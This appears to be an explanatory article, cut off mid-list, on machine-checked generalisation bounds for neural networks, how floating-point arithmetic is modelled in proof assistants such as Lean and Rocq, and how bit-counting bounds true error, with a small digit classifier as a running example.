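# Verified generalisation bounds and floating-point behaviour of neural networks

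## Trained networks, error rates and machine-checked proofs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights, which a training program sets by working through examples. Developers can count how often the network errs on examples they have collected, but they want to know how often it will err on new inputs. A generalisation bound is a theorem that the error rate on new inputs exceeds the rate on the collected examples by at most a certain margin, except with a small, stated probability.

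Researchers have proved such theorems in proof assistants, software that checks every step of a proof. This removes most of the doubt about the mathematics, but the theorem may not hold for the network that runs in a phone or a car. That network is a program that stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds its results, while the theorem may concern an idealised version of it.

### A digit classifier and its two error rates

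George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, a framework for defining, running and verifying neural networks inside the proof assistant Lean, include a classifier of handwritten digits small enough to describe completely. Its input is an image of 8 by 8 pixels, which makes 64 numbers x₁ to x₆₄. For each of the ten digits i it computes a score

sᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ

and predicts the digit with the highest score. There are 640 weights W and ten offsets b, so 650 numbers fix the whole classifier. It is a network with a single layer. Larger networks pass the outputs of one such layer through a simple nonlinear function (a common choice replaces every negative number with zero) and feed the results to the next layer.

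Training starts from more or less arbitrary weights and a collection of images labelled with their correct digits. A loss function turns the ten scores for an image into one number, which grows as the correct digit's score falls relative to the others. The training program calculates whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the average loss, changes all the weights slightly, and repeats this many times. The finished classifier then uses the final weights without changing them.

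This classifier gave the right digit for 349 of 360 test images, so its measured error on that sample is 11/360, about 3.1%. Its true error is the probability that it misreads a new image drawn from the same source. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, points out that nobody can observe the true error, because nobody knows the distribution that examples come from. One can only bound it from a sample.

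The two rates can differ greatly. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of a predictor that stores its training examples, repeats the recorded label for any input it has stored, and answers 0 to everything else. Its error on the training data is zero. Applied to images of digits, it would answer "0" for almost every new image, and if the ten digits are equally common it would be wrong nine times in ten. When a predictor fits its training data much better than it fits new data, this is called overfitting.

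Inferring true error from measured error requires some link between the sample and the world, usually the assumption that each example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution over pairs of inputs and correct answers. Langford calls this the only unverifiable assumption in the theory, and all the results depend on it. In weather forecasting, it holds roughly if the recorded days are far apart, but poorly if they are consecutive. In digit recognition, twenty images of one person's handwriting are not independent draws, because a classifier that misreads one of that writer's sevens will probably misread the rest. The fixed distribution matters as much as the independence, since a bound proved for one source of images does not automatically apply to another.

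### Hoeffding's inequality for a model fixed in advance

Suppose the weights are final before anyone draws the test images. Each image then behaves like the toss of a biased coin which comes up "wrong" with probability p, the true error, and the number of wrong answers among m images follows the binomial distribution. The danger is a lucky sample, one with far fewer errors than pm. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of that. Writing p̂ for the measured error,

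Pr[ p > p̂ + ε ] ≤ exp(−2mε²) for every ε > 0.

The probability here concerns the draw of the sample; p is a fixed number, unknown but not random. Langford reaches the result in two steps. The chance of seeing k or fewer errors, where q = k/m is less than p, is at most exp(−m · KL(q‖p)), with KL(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)), a measure of how far apart two coins are. That quantity is never smaller than 2(p−q)², which gives the exponent above. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε turns the inequality into a bound one can use. With probability at least 1−δ,

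p ≤ p̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ).

For the digit classifier, m is 360. With δ = 0.05, the margin is 6.5 percentage points, so the bound on true error is about 9.5%. With δ at one in a billion, the margin is 17 points and the bound about 20%. The margin grows slowly as δ shrinks because δ enters only through a logarithm under a square root. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. Part of the slack comes from the formula rather than the data. Computing the binomial tail exactly, as Langford recommends, lowers the bound at δ = 0.05 from 9.5% to about 5%. The improvement is greatest when the measured error is small.

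The failure probability δ limits the chance of drawing a sample that gives a bound below the true error. It is not the chance that the classifier gets the next digit wrong. If a thousand laboratories each drew their own 360 images and computed a bound with δ = 0.05, on average at most fifty would get a bound below the true error, and none of those fifty could tell from its own data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe δ as the probability of a nonrepresentative sample.

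The formula requires the model to be fixed in advance. In Langford's account, the learner has to commit to a classifier without knowledge of the test examples. Training data fail this condition because the training program used those images to choose the weights. If the formula were applied to the memorising predictor's error on a million training images, it would bound the true error at about a tenth of a percent, when the actual figure would be 90%. A bound from training error has to account for every model that training might have returned, usually through the union bound, and how much this loosens the bound depends on the number of such models.

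### Proof assistants and the trusted base

A reader can check the proof of Hoeffding's inequality by hand in an afternoon. Proofs about whole learning procedures are much longer and have side conditions that are easy to omit, which is the main reason to write them in a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle. The user writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language, and the software accepts the theorem only if each step follows by the rules of its logic.

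In Lean, programs called tactics look for proof steps and assemble them into a complete proof term, which a separate small program, the kernel, then checks. The Lean Language Reference explains that a bug in a tactic therefore cannot by itself make Lean accept a false theorem.

The user then has a statement that follows from certain definitions and axioms. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. Three are standard, sorryAx indicates an unfinished proof, and any others are assumptions that somebody added. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement is the one its author meant, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* states explicitly. This matters in practice for error bounds, because Lean accepts a proved theorem that assumes real-number weights or independent examples even if the assumption does not fit the network somebody plans to run.

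The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a checked theorem to hold of the running program. It includes the kernel, and kernels have bugs. In July 2026 a point release, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), fixed a flaw that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept any theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) records fixes for three more ways to prove "False", from which every other statement follows. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found them using the company's internal models. All three required input constructed to exploit them, so they give little reason to doubt a learning-theory proof written in good faith. They matter more for proofs from an unknown or unreviewed source, including those an AI system wrote. The Lean documentation advises rechecking such proofs with several independently written kernels.

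When a theorem is about a program, the trusted base also includes the compiler, the runtime library, the hardware and any unverified script that loads data. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes an experiment from April 2026 that gives some idea of where errors then occur. An AI agent ran lean-zip, a data-compression library written and proved correct in Lean, on malformed inputs after the proofs had been removed. In about 105 million runs, the agent found no memory faults in the library's Lean code. It found a buffer overflow in Lean's own runtime, on which that code depends, and a crash in the part that reads archive headers, which had no proofs. In a digit classifier, the corresponding parts would be the script that reads the weights from a file and the one that scales the pixels.

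### Three statements that share the name "verification"

A bound on average error, such as the one from Hoeffding's inequality, limits how often the classifier errs on inputs drawn from a distribution, but does not guarantee that it will classify any particular image correctly.

Much of the literature on neural-network verification concerns properties of every input in a region. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) states the standard case, robustness: given an image x\*, show that every input within distance ε of x\* receives the same label as x\*. Unlike a generalisation bound, this claim involves no distribution and no δ, and one exception refutes it. For a linear classifier, if no pixel changes by more than ε, the lead of digit c over digit i can shrink by at most ε · Σⱼ |W_cj − W_ij|. In exact arithmetic, the prediction c therefore holds throughout the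 region if its lead over every other digit at x\* is larger than that.

George and colleagues ran such a check on the digit classifier with ε = 0.02. The classifier labelled 349 of the 360 test images correctly, but the checker certified only 318 as robust, so at least 31 correctly labelled images have no certificate. A missing certificate means that the checker could not prove robustness; a harmful change of pixels may or may not exist. Each certificate covers infinitely many inputs, but all of them are close to a test image, so the certificates do not by themselves bound the error on new images.

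An implementation is correct if it meets its specification. For example, the main theorem of lean-zip is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte gives back the original. For a classifier, the specification might be the score formula above. A program could meet that specification on every input and still misread half of all digits if the weights are poor. A program with a small arithmetic bug may also have an excellent error rate, and a test-set bound would apply to the program with that bug.

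### Two functions with the same weights

The score formula describes at least two functions, one in exact arithmetic and one that a computer evaluates with rounding. A computer stores a floating-point number, or float, in a fixed number of bits, so it can represent only finitely many numbers. When the exact result of an operation falls between two of them, the computer rounds it to one that it can store.

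Rounding makes the order of additions matter. In binary32, the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 has no exact representation and rounds to 2²⁴ under the usual rule. Computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right therefore gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. The result also depends on the format, and Szász and colleagues note that the left-to-right sum is 1 in double precision. George, Adkisson and Anandkumar (2026), in *FloatLib*, a Lean library of verified floating-point arithmetic, add that even a single step of a score is ambiguous. A processor may round after multiplying and again after adding, or it may do both operations together and round once. Both procedures implement the same formula over the real numbers, but they can return different results.

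The real-number network is the function that the formulas define in exact arithmetic, and the floating-point program is the function that a machine computes with rounding. Szász and colleagues write the network as f(x; θ), where θ stands for the weights, and the program as r(x; θ, E), where E is the execution environment, which includes the hardware, the libraries, the number format and the order of operations. Moving the same weights to another machine leaves f unchanged but may change r. On parallel hardware the order of additions can vary between runs, in which case r(x; θ, E) is a set of possible outputs instead of a single one.

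For the digit classifier, rounding will usually change only the last few bits of each score, and the predicted digit changes only if the top two scores swap order. This suggests a small effect on average error. A claim about every input in a region is less secure, because it must also hold where the top two scores are nearly tied. The effect is also not always small, since Szász and colleagues constructed networks that detect features of their environment and change their behaviour accordingly.

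Existing proofs differ in whether they cover floating-point arithmetic. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) proves its bound for families of real-valued functions, with no rounding in the model. TorchLean can interpret one network over the real numbers or over a bit-level definition of binary32 written in Lean, and its developers treat agreement between that definition and the hardware as a separate matter. Similarly, proofs about Lean's built-in floats use a logical model, while compiled programs use the processor's native operations. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Floating-Point Numbers*, extensive testing supports the match between them. A test-set bound applies to the function as it was actually computed. Hoeffding's inequality holds for whatever function the program and its environment computed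 when they produced the 349 correct answers, provided that the function was fixed beforehand.

A deployed classifier may use different arithmetic, run on a different machine, or receive different inputs from those assumed in a machine-checked theorem. Applying the theorem to the classifier therefore requires knowing which function the proof covers and under what conditions it holds for the model in use.

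## How floating-point numbers are represented as bit vectors in proofs

A theorem about a floating-point program, rather than a real-number network, requires definitions of floats and how they are added. The most literal definitions start from the bits the computer stores.

### The binary32 layout

A binary32 number occupies 32 bits. The first bit is the sign s. The next eight, read as an ordinary binary integer, form the exponent field E, which runs from 0 to 255. The last 23 form the fraction field F, from 0 to 2²³ − 1. For most patterns the value is

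(−1)ˢ · (1 + F/2²³) · 2^(E−127).

This is scientific notation in base 2. Subtracting 127, the bias, lets an unsigned field express negative exponents. In base 2 the leading digit of a nonzero number is always 1, so the format leaves it out, and 23 stored bits give 24 bits of precision. The exponent fields 0 and 255 have special meanings:

| Exponent field E | Fraction field F | Meaning | Number of patterns |
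|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0 or −0 | 2 |
| 0 | not 0 | subnormal number, (−1)ˢ · F · 2⁻¹⁴⁹ | 16,777,214 |
| 1 to 254 | any | normal number, by the formula above | 4,261,412,864 |
| 255 | 0 | +∞ or −∞ | 2 |
| 255 | not 0 | NaN, "not a number" | 16,777,214 |

Subnormal numbers fill the gap between zero and the smallest normal number, 2⁻¹²⁶, in equal steps. Overflow, where a result exceeds the largest finite number (about 3.4 × 10³⁸), gives an infinity, and so does dividing a nonzero number by zero. Undefined operations such as 0/0 give a NaN.

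Take the pattern 0x40490FDB, in which each character after the "0x" stands for four bits. Written out and split into its fields, it is

0 10000000 10010010000111111011011.

The sign is positive, E is 128 and F is 4,788,187. The value is therefore (1 + 4,788,187/8,388,608) · 2, or about 3.14159274. This is the binary32 number closest to π, and it is too large by about 0.00000009.

Proof libraries usually decode to integers instead of fractions. In FloatLib, George and colleagues turn each finite pattern into (−1)ˢ · m · 2^q, where m is a natural number and q is an integer. For the pattern above, m is 2²³ + F = 13,176,795 and q is E − 150 = −22. Lean can calculate with these integers exactly. The same definitions cover any format with e exponent bits and f fraction bits, stored as a bit vector of length 1 + e + f. For binary32, e = 8 and f = 23.

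### Patterns and values

The 2³² (4,294,967,296) binary32 bit patterns represent 4,278,190,079 distinct real numbers. Of the patterns, 16,777,214 are NaNs and two are infinities, and the two zeros represent the same real number.

The choice between counting bit patterns and counting real values matters for an error bound that depends on how many different models training could have produced. Such a bound can safely count bit patterns, because a stored weight can affect the program only through its bits. This adds very little to the count. The 650 numbers in the digit classifier take up 20,800 bits, and leaving out the NaNs, the infinities and the second zero would save fewer than four bits in total. Counting real values could give too low a count, since a program can tell the two zeros apart by dividing 1 by each, which gives +∞ for +0 and −∞ for −0.

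The IEEE 754 floating-point standard defines a comparison, usually written ==, in which +0 equals −0 and a NaN does not equal itself. Under logical equality, everything equals itself and a function gives equal results for equal inputs. The Lean Language Reference points out that == breaks both rules. A formal model therefore needs both == and logical equality. In recent versions of Lean, logical equality of floats compares bit patterns, so a user can prove that 0.0 and −0.0 differ even though == returns true for them.

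NaNs cause further trouble because the standard does not fully specify which of the many NaN patterns an operation returns. *Module Floats*, part of CompCert, a C compiler written in Rocq with a machine-checked proof of correctness, defines the choice of NaN separately for each type of processor. When several inputs of xy + z are NaNs, x86 processors check x first and ARM processors check z first. *Module Floats* also proves that the conversion between 64-bit floats and their bit patterns is one-to-one. In CompCert, even x + y = y + x requires that at least one of the two inputs not be a NaN.

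### Adding 1 to 2²⁴

A bit-level definition of addition decodes both bit patterns, adds the numbers exactly, rounds the sum once and encodes the result. These are the steps for 2²⁴ + 1 in binary32:

1. Unpack. The pattern for 2²⁴ is 0x4B800000, with E = 151 and F = 0, so it decodes to 2²³ · 2¹. The pattern for 1 is 0x3F800000, with E = 127 and F = 0, and it decodes to 2²³ · 2⁻²³.
2. Align. To give both numbers the same power of two, rewrite 2²⁴ as 2⁴⁷ · 2⁻²³.
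3. Add. The sum is (2⁴⁷ + 2²³) · 2⁻²³, which is exactly 16,777,217.
4. Round. This number needs 25 bits of precision and binary32 has 24. Just above 2²⁴, representable numbers are 2 apart, so the sum lies halfway between 8,388,608 · 2 and 8,388,609 · 2. The usual rule for ties chooses the even integer, 8,388,608.
5. Pack. The result 2²³ · 2¹ has E = 151 and F = 0, which is 0x4B800000 again.

In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1. The subtraction is exact, so the whole error comes from the addition. George and colleagues prove a version of Sterbenz's lemma for bit patterns, which states that if neither of two positive floats is more than twice the other, their difference needs no rounding. The error of 1 is small relative to 2²⁴, but after the subtraction it is as large as the correct answer.

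Addition of floats is therefore not associative, even without cancellation. In binary32, (2²⁴ + 1) + 1 is 2²⁴, but 2²⁴ + (1 + 1) is 2²⁴ + 2. A binary32 counter incremented by 1 at a time stops increasing at 2²⁴ (16,777,216).

The result of a computation also depends on where the program rounds. George and colleagues give the example of computing (1 + 2⁻⁹)(1 − 2⁻⁹) − 1 in a 24-bit format with 15 fraction bits. A processor that multiplies and adds in one operation, rounding only at the end, returns the exact answer, −2⁻¹⁸. A processor that rounds the product first gets 1 for the product, and then 0 after subtracting. A formal definition of the network therefore has to specify where each rounding happens.

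### Floats defined only by axioms

The easiest way to put floats into a proof assistant is to leave them undefined. The user declares a type, some operations on it, and axioms stating the properties the proof needs. MLCert, a Rocq framework for machine-checked generalisation bounds, treats its floating-point operations this way. *Flean*, a Lean library, models floats in detail but is meant to connect the results to Lean's built-in floats through a set of axioms.

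This is enough for a proof that only counts models, because such a proof needs a limit on the number of floats but no facts about rounding. Working out 2²⁴ + 1 requires more, unless some axiom gives the answer.

The trusted base now includes every axiom, and a plausible axiom can be false. Suppose someone adds the axiom that x == y implies that x and y are identical. Since +0 == −0, the two zeros would be identical, and so would 1/+0 and 1/−0, which are +∞ and −∞. A proof that the two infinities differ would then give a contradiction, from which anything can be proved.

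Until August 2026, Lean's own floats were opaque, meaning that the kernel had no definition to compute with and could not even confirm that 0.0 equals 0.0 + 0.0. According to the Lean Language Reference, users could work around this with the tactic native_decide, which runs compiled code and records the answer as a new axiom. Using it adds Lean's compiler, its interpreter and the low-level implementations of its operators to the trusted base.

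According to the release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (10 August 2026), the built-in floating-point types now wrap a bit-level model, and the kernel can prove by calculation that 0.1 + 0.2 is not 0.3. The tests that compare this model with the processor's own operations draw on test cases from Berkeley TestFloat, a standard test suite.

### Executable bit-level definitions

A bit-level model defines each operation on every possible pair of bit patterns, using steps like those for 2²⁴ + 1. A user can prove exact statements about a program's output, including the sign of a zero or where a NaN appears, and can run the definitions to see what they return.

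These proofs are laborious because they have to treat normal results, subnormal results and rounding that carries into the next exponent as separate cases. Running the definitions directly is also slow. For example, aligning 2¹²⁷ with 2⁻¹⁴⁹ produces a 277-bit integer, although almost all of its bits are irrelevant to a 24-bit result. Processors avoid this by keeping a few extra bits, one of which records only whether any of the discarded bits was a 1.

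George and colleagues prove that FloatLib's faster routines return the same bit pattern as its slow reference definition on every input, so theorems about the reference also apply to the faster routines. For small formats, they replace the arithmetic with lookup tables verified in Lean.

We still have to trust that the definition matches the standard and the hardware. FloatLib agreed with TestFloat in more than 102 million evaluations, which is strong evidence against an ordinary mistake. But binary32 addition alone has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs (about 18 billion billion), so no test suite can cover them all.

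### Rounding on the real numbers

In most proofs, Flocq, a Rocq library by Sylvie Boldo and Guillaume Melquiond, represents floats as real numbers from a discrete set rather than as bit vectors. An operation computes the exact real result and then rounds it to a nearby number in that set.

FloatLib and TorchLean both adopt this theory. For a nonzero real number x, find the integer e for which 2^(e−1) ≤ |x| < 2^e. A function φ, which defines the format, then gives the grid spacing around x as 2^c, where c = φ(e). The rounded value is

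R(x) = rnd(x · 2^(−c)) · 2^c,

where rnd picks the nearest integer, or the even one in a tie. For binary32, φ(e) = max(e − 24, −149). The 24 is the precision, and the −149 stops the grid from getting finer near zero, which produces the subnormal numbers. With x = 2²⁴ + 1, e is 25 and c is 1. Half of x is 8,388,608.5, which rounds to 8,388,608, so R(x) is 2²⁴ as before. A constant φ gives fixed-point numbers, and dropping the −149 gives floats that never underflow. One set of proofs can therefore serve many formats.

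The main benefit is a short theorem that bounds rounding error. Rounding moves x by at most half the grid spacing, and if |x| is at least 2⁻¹²⁶, the relative error is at most 2⁻²⁴. Errors from successive operations then combine by ordinary algebra. In the digit classifier, a score is the sum of an offset and 64 products. Each product is rounded once in the multiplication and at most 64 times in the additions. Barring overflow and underflow, the computed score therefore differs from the exact one by at most about 65 · 2⁻²⁴, or four millionths, of |bᵢ| + Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ xⱼ|. This bound holds for every order of addition, even though different orders can give different bits.

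The survey *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes Tunnell's library for the Lean proof assistant, with proofs of error bounds for sums and dot products in binary32 and binary64. The bounds cover both adding the terms one after another and adding them in pairs.

The grid has no largest number, no infinities, no NaNs and only one zero. Applying its theorems to actual patterns requires a further theorem linking the two models. In FloatLib's linking theorem for addition, if two patterns and their computed sum are all finite, the value of that sum is R applied to the exact sum of the patterns' values. Users of the theorem must show separately that the results stay finite.

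### Solvers and Boolean circuits

The last approach uses an SMT solver, a program that automatically searches for values satisfying a logical formula or shows that there are none. SMT-LIB, the common input language for these solvers, includes a theory of floating-point arithmetic that follows IEEE 754, except that it treats all NaNs as a single value. To prove that a property holds for all inputs, one uses the solver to search for an input that violates it. For example, a search for finite single-precision floats a and b where (a + b) − a differs from b could return a = 2²⁴ and b = 1.

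Many solvers use bit-blasting, which introduces a true-or-false variable for each bit and translates every operation into a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates. The circuit for addition compares the exponents, shifts one number, adds and rounds. A second program then searches for an assignment of the variables that makes the resulting formula true.

opencompl's *fp.lean* brings this method into Lean. One of its theorems states that multiplying by 1 returns the same pattern for every number that is not a NaN, in an 8-bit format with five exponent bits and two fraction bits, under every rounding mode. After some simplification, the tactic bv_decide finds the proof automatically. The developer of Flean calls this approach "almost certainly the most practical", although Flean itself does not use it.

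The amount of work a solver must do depends on the size of the circuit. Multiplying two 24-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes 576 one-bit products, plus the additions, and computing a single score in the digit classifier takes 64 such multiplications. Fixed weights allow some simplification, but solvers still work much better on short pieces of arithmetic than on whole networks.

The user has to trust the translation into circuits and, unless the solver's answer comes with a certificate that a proof assistant can check, the answer too. The fp.lean developers compare their circuits exhaustively, bit for bit, with two other libraries. Tools also share the SMT-LIB definitions of floats. Why3 is a program-verification tool that can call many different provers. Its *Standard Library index* adopts these definitions and supplies axioms to provers that have no float support of their own.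 The Isabelle library *IEEE Floating Point* gained a translation into SMT-LIB in 2023, along with a model that has only one NaN.

### TorchLean's two models of binary32

TorchLean combines a bit-level model with rounding on the reals. It offers exact real numbers, intervals, and three versions of binary32, which TorchLean's *Float32* distinguishes. IEEE32Exec is an executable definition on raw 32-bit patterns. FP32 is a grid model in the style of Flocq that covers only finite numbers. The third is Lean's built-in Float32, which runs fast on the processor.

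George and colleagues prove a theorem connecting the first two. For addition, written ⊕ when IEEE32Exec performs it, the theorem reads

toReal(x ⊕ y) = Round₃₂( toReal(x) + toReal(y) ),

where toReal gives the real value of a finite pattern and Round₃₂ is rounding to the binary32 grid. Corresponding statements hold for subtraction, multiplication, division, square root, minimum and maximum. The result extends to any expression built from these operations, as long as every intermediate result is finite. Subnormal numbers satisfy this condition. Overflow and NaNs do not, and the theorem has to exclude them because the two models disagree there. Doubling the largest finite number gives infinity in IEEE32Exec but an ordinary number near 6.8 × 10³⁸ in FP32.

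Neural networks do run into this limit, because classifiers often turn scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, and e⁸⁹ is already too large for binary32. A naive program overflows or returns a NaN, but subtracting the largest score first keeps the results finite. George and colleagues list this failure among the bugs that a real-number proof would miss. Another reason the exponential is outside the theorem is that IEEE 754 does not fix its result to the last bit the way it does for addition. TorchLean provides a version that always gives the same answer for the same input, but its developers do not claim that it matches any particular processor or library.

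Together, the models let a user carry a result from real numbers to floats. TorchLean's *Float32 Soundness* explains that if an exact output exceeds a threshold by more than ε, and the rounded output is within ε of the exact one, the rounded output also exceeds the threshold. In the digit classifier, rounding can change both the winning score and its rival. If the winner's exact lead is larger than the two rounding errors combined, every order of addition gives the same digit. If the lead is smaller, the argument does not establish whether the digit stays the same.

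### Runtime floats and GPU code

None of these theorems is about a physical processor. To apply them to one, George and colleagues add an explicit hypothesis that the machine's arithmetic agrees with IEEE32Exec on finite numbers. A theorem about deployed code then includes this hypothesis in its statement. Justifying it requires specifying how the machine rounds, whether it replaces subnormal numbers with zero, whether it fuses multiplications with additions, and in what order it adds. The paper does not prove the hypothesis for any machine.

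Before Lean 4.33.0, Lean's built-in floats were opaque to its kernel. That release removed the obstacle with a new model of floats, but it did not prove that processors follow the model. According to TorchLean's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, by November 2026 TorchLean had adopted FloatLib for its binary32 arithmetic and a tactic that reads an operator's code and proves a bound on the operator's rounding error in every IEEE format. TorchLean's GPU code remains outside the Lean proofs.

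Lean declares the inputs and outputs of a GPU routine but does not define how the routine computes its result. The paper attaches a condition to each routine: its result must match the Lean definition, exactly or within a stated tolerance. Where nobody has proved this, it is recorded as an assumption, which tests may support. Such an assumption may not be apparent from a theorem's name. For example, TorchLean includes a proof that FlashAttention, a fast GPU method for an operation central to language models, equals the standard operation. The fast method differs mainly in how it divides the work into tiles, and the Lean specification ignores the tile sizes when it defines the result. The theorem is therefore useful for replacing one formula with another, but George and colleagues do not present it as a verification of any GPU program.

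### What TorchLean's checker has certified

The digit classifier is the simplest case, with 318 of 360 images certified. The checker took an average of 0.032 milliseconds per image.

George and colleagues also tried to prove 30 properties of larger digit-recognition networks, in the format of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers. Inside Lean, passing simple intervals from layer to layer proved none of them. A method that bounds each value above and below by linear functions of the input proved 6 in about 23 seconds. An external tool that tightens those linear bounds found bounds for 13 in under 8 seconds on a GPU. Its findings count as TorchLean results only once the Lean checker has replayed them.

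The six properties checked in Lean are also less secure than they might seem, because the checker used Lean's fast built-in 64-bit floats. With ordinary rounding, an interval calculation can exclude the true answer. In binary32, adding the intervals [2²⁴, 2²⁴] and [1, 1] gives [2²⁴, 2²⁴], which does not contain the true sum, 2²⁴ + 1. Directed rounding, which rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, gives [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2], which contains it. George and colleagues report a similar failure in their stress tests, where IEEE32Exec with directed rounding enclosed a sum and the built-in Float32 did not. The same failure happens in 64-bit floats from 2⁵³ upwards, and on a smaller scale wherever a result needs rounding.

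Errors of that size are unlikely to have changed any of the six verdicts, but the verdicts depend on Lean's compiler and the processor as well as on the kernel. Similarly, according to TorchLean's documentation, a checker that accepts a certificate has not by itself produced a Lean proof. A proof also requires a theorem that the checker is sound and kernel-checked evidence that it accepted the certificate.

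Running everything in the bit-level model would remove some of this dependence, but it would be much slower. In another experiment, a neural network controls a physical system, and a second network supplies a quantity that should fall over time if the system is stable. One stage searches for states where the quantity does not fall. With the same starting weights and ten candidate states, the Python version took about 0.015 seconds and flagged nine candidates, while TorchLean with IEEE32Exec took about 1,212 seconds, some 80,000 times as long, and flagged seven. The timings compare PyTorch, a heavily optimised library, with all of TorchLean, so the bit-level arithmetic accounts for only part of the difference.

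### Eight bits and fewer

Developers often store weights in much smaller formats to save memory, and these are easier to check exhaustively. An 8-bit format has 256 patterns, so an operation on two numbers has only 65,536 possible input pairs. Under IEEE conventions, the format with five exponent bits and two fraction bits has six patterns for NaNs and two for infinities.

Small formats vary more than large ones in how they handle special cases. On overflow, some return infinity, while others saturate, returning the largest finite number. Formal models of small formats are recent. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* describes FLoPS, a 2026 Lean library for P3109, a family of narrow formats that the IEEE is standardising. FLoPS covers saturation and stochastic rounding, which rounds a result up or down at random. Under stochastic rounding, the inputs no longer determine the output,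 so the library's proofs bound the average error of a sum.

In block-scaled formats, a block of numbers shares one scale, and each number's value is the value of its short code multiplied by that scale. The bits of a single weight therefore do not determine its value, because the same code can represent different values in different blocks. FloatLib handles this by making the scale part of the context in which rounding takes place. There are again more bit patterns than values, since a block of zeros represents the same numbers whatever its scale.

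In a common arrangement, each block of 32 numbers shares one 8-bit scale. With 4-bit codes, the 650 numbers of the digit classifier would fill 21 blocks and take up 2,768 bits instead of 20,800.

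## Bounding a network's true error by counting the bits of its weights

The number of bits in a classifier's weights limits how many different classifiers training could have produced. The digit classifier's weights take up 20,800 bits, so they have at most 2^20,800 possible settings. Because this number is finite, it is possible to bound the classifier's true error using training data.

In *Certifying the True Error*, Bagnall and Stewart (2019) used this count to prove a machine-checked bound on the true error of executable networks. They wrote their system, MLCert, in Rocq and describe it as the first to build executable models with generalisation guarantees certified in a theorem prover.

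### From one model to every model that training could return

Hoeffding's inequality alone does not cover training error, because training selects a model that does well on one sample, and some models do well on it by luck. Suppose a test has 20 yes-or-no questions and about a million people (2²⁰) guess every answer. On average, one of them gets all 20 right and so has a measured error of zero, even though their true error is 50%.

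The union bound accounts for this kind of luck. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, however the events are related. Let H be the hypothesis class, the set of all models that training could return, and let |H| be the number of models in it. For each model h, the bad event is that its true error p(h) exceeds its measured error p̂(h) by more than ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, each of these events has a probability of at most exp(−2mε²), so

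Pr[ some h in H has p(h) > p̂(h) + ε ] ≤ |H| · exp(−2mε²).

If none of the bad events happens, the bound holds for every model in H at once, including whichever one training selects. It therefore holds no matter how the training program uses the data.

If B bits determine the model, |H| is at most 2^B. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( (B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

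With B = 0, this is the earlier formula for a model fixed in advance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the bound grows with the logarithm of |H| rather than with |H| itself, and this is why such huge classes are manageable. A margin of ten percentage points requires about 35 examples per bit. With fewer than about 0.35 examples per bit, ε is above 1 and the bound is useless.

For the digit classifier with δ = 0.05, guaranteeing that the true error is at most ten percentage points above the training error would take about 721,000 training images, while the same margin above the test error would take only 150 test images.

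Choosing from a short list of candidates widens the margin only slightly. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that choosing among finished models with a validation set is the same as learning from a smaller hypothesis class. With 40,000 validation images and δ at one in a billion, the margin is 1.6 points for a single model and 1.8 points for the best of 100.

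The bound is also much tighter for a model that makes no mistakes on its training data. A model with true error above ε gets all m examples right with probability at most (1−ε)^m ≤ exp(−εm). The union bound then limits the true error of any model with no training mistakes to (B ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m, with no square root. At 35 examples per bit, this is about 2% instead of 10%. The bound is tighter because the proof only has to rule out a high-error model making no mistakes on the sample, which is easier than estimating every model's error.

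### The discretization trick

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this way of counting the "discretization trick". A model with d parameters may belong to an infinite class in theory, but a computer that stores each parameter as a 64-bit float can represent at most 2^(64d) versions of it. They recommend the trick for rough estimates of how many examples a learner needs, but note the drawback that the answer depends on how the machine represents real numbers.

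Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of a classifier with a single parameter, a threshold, which answers 1 for every input below the threshold and 0 for the rest. Suppose the correct labels follow some rule of this kind exactly. To guarantee a true error of at most 10% with δ = 0.05, the bit-counting bound requires 474 examples if the threshold is a 64-bit number and 918 if it is a 128-bit number. They prove that 37 are enough even when the threshold can be any real number. The bit-counting bound requires more examples for every bit, though most of the bits only move the threshold by amounts too small to change the label of any input likely to turn up.

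*A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) has a similar bound for d parameters of b bits each, again with a term of bd ln 2. The tutorial includes it mainly because it is simple and has an intuitive proof, though it prefers a more general theorem that allows weights of infinite precision. The idea was therefore not new in 2019, and Bagnall and Stewart's contribution was to prove the bound in Rocq and connect it to trained networks.

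### Learners as probabilistic programs

MLCert defines a learner as two functions. The first, predict, takes weights and an input and returns a label. The second, update, takes an example and the current weights and returns new weights. Training applies update to each example in turn, for as many passes through the data as the user chooses.

The simplest learner in MLCert is the perceptron. Its weights are n binary32 numbers w and an offset b, and it outputs "yes" for an example x if w·x + b is positive. The update function changes the weights only after a wrong output, when it adds a multiple of x to w or subtracts it, depending on the correct label.

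To state a theorem about a learner, Bagnall and Stewart write the whole experiment as a short program with random choices:

1. Draw m examples independently from a distribution D.
2. Train on them to get weights p.
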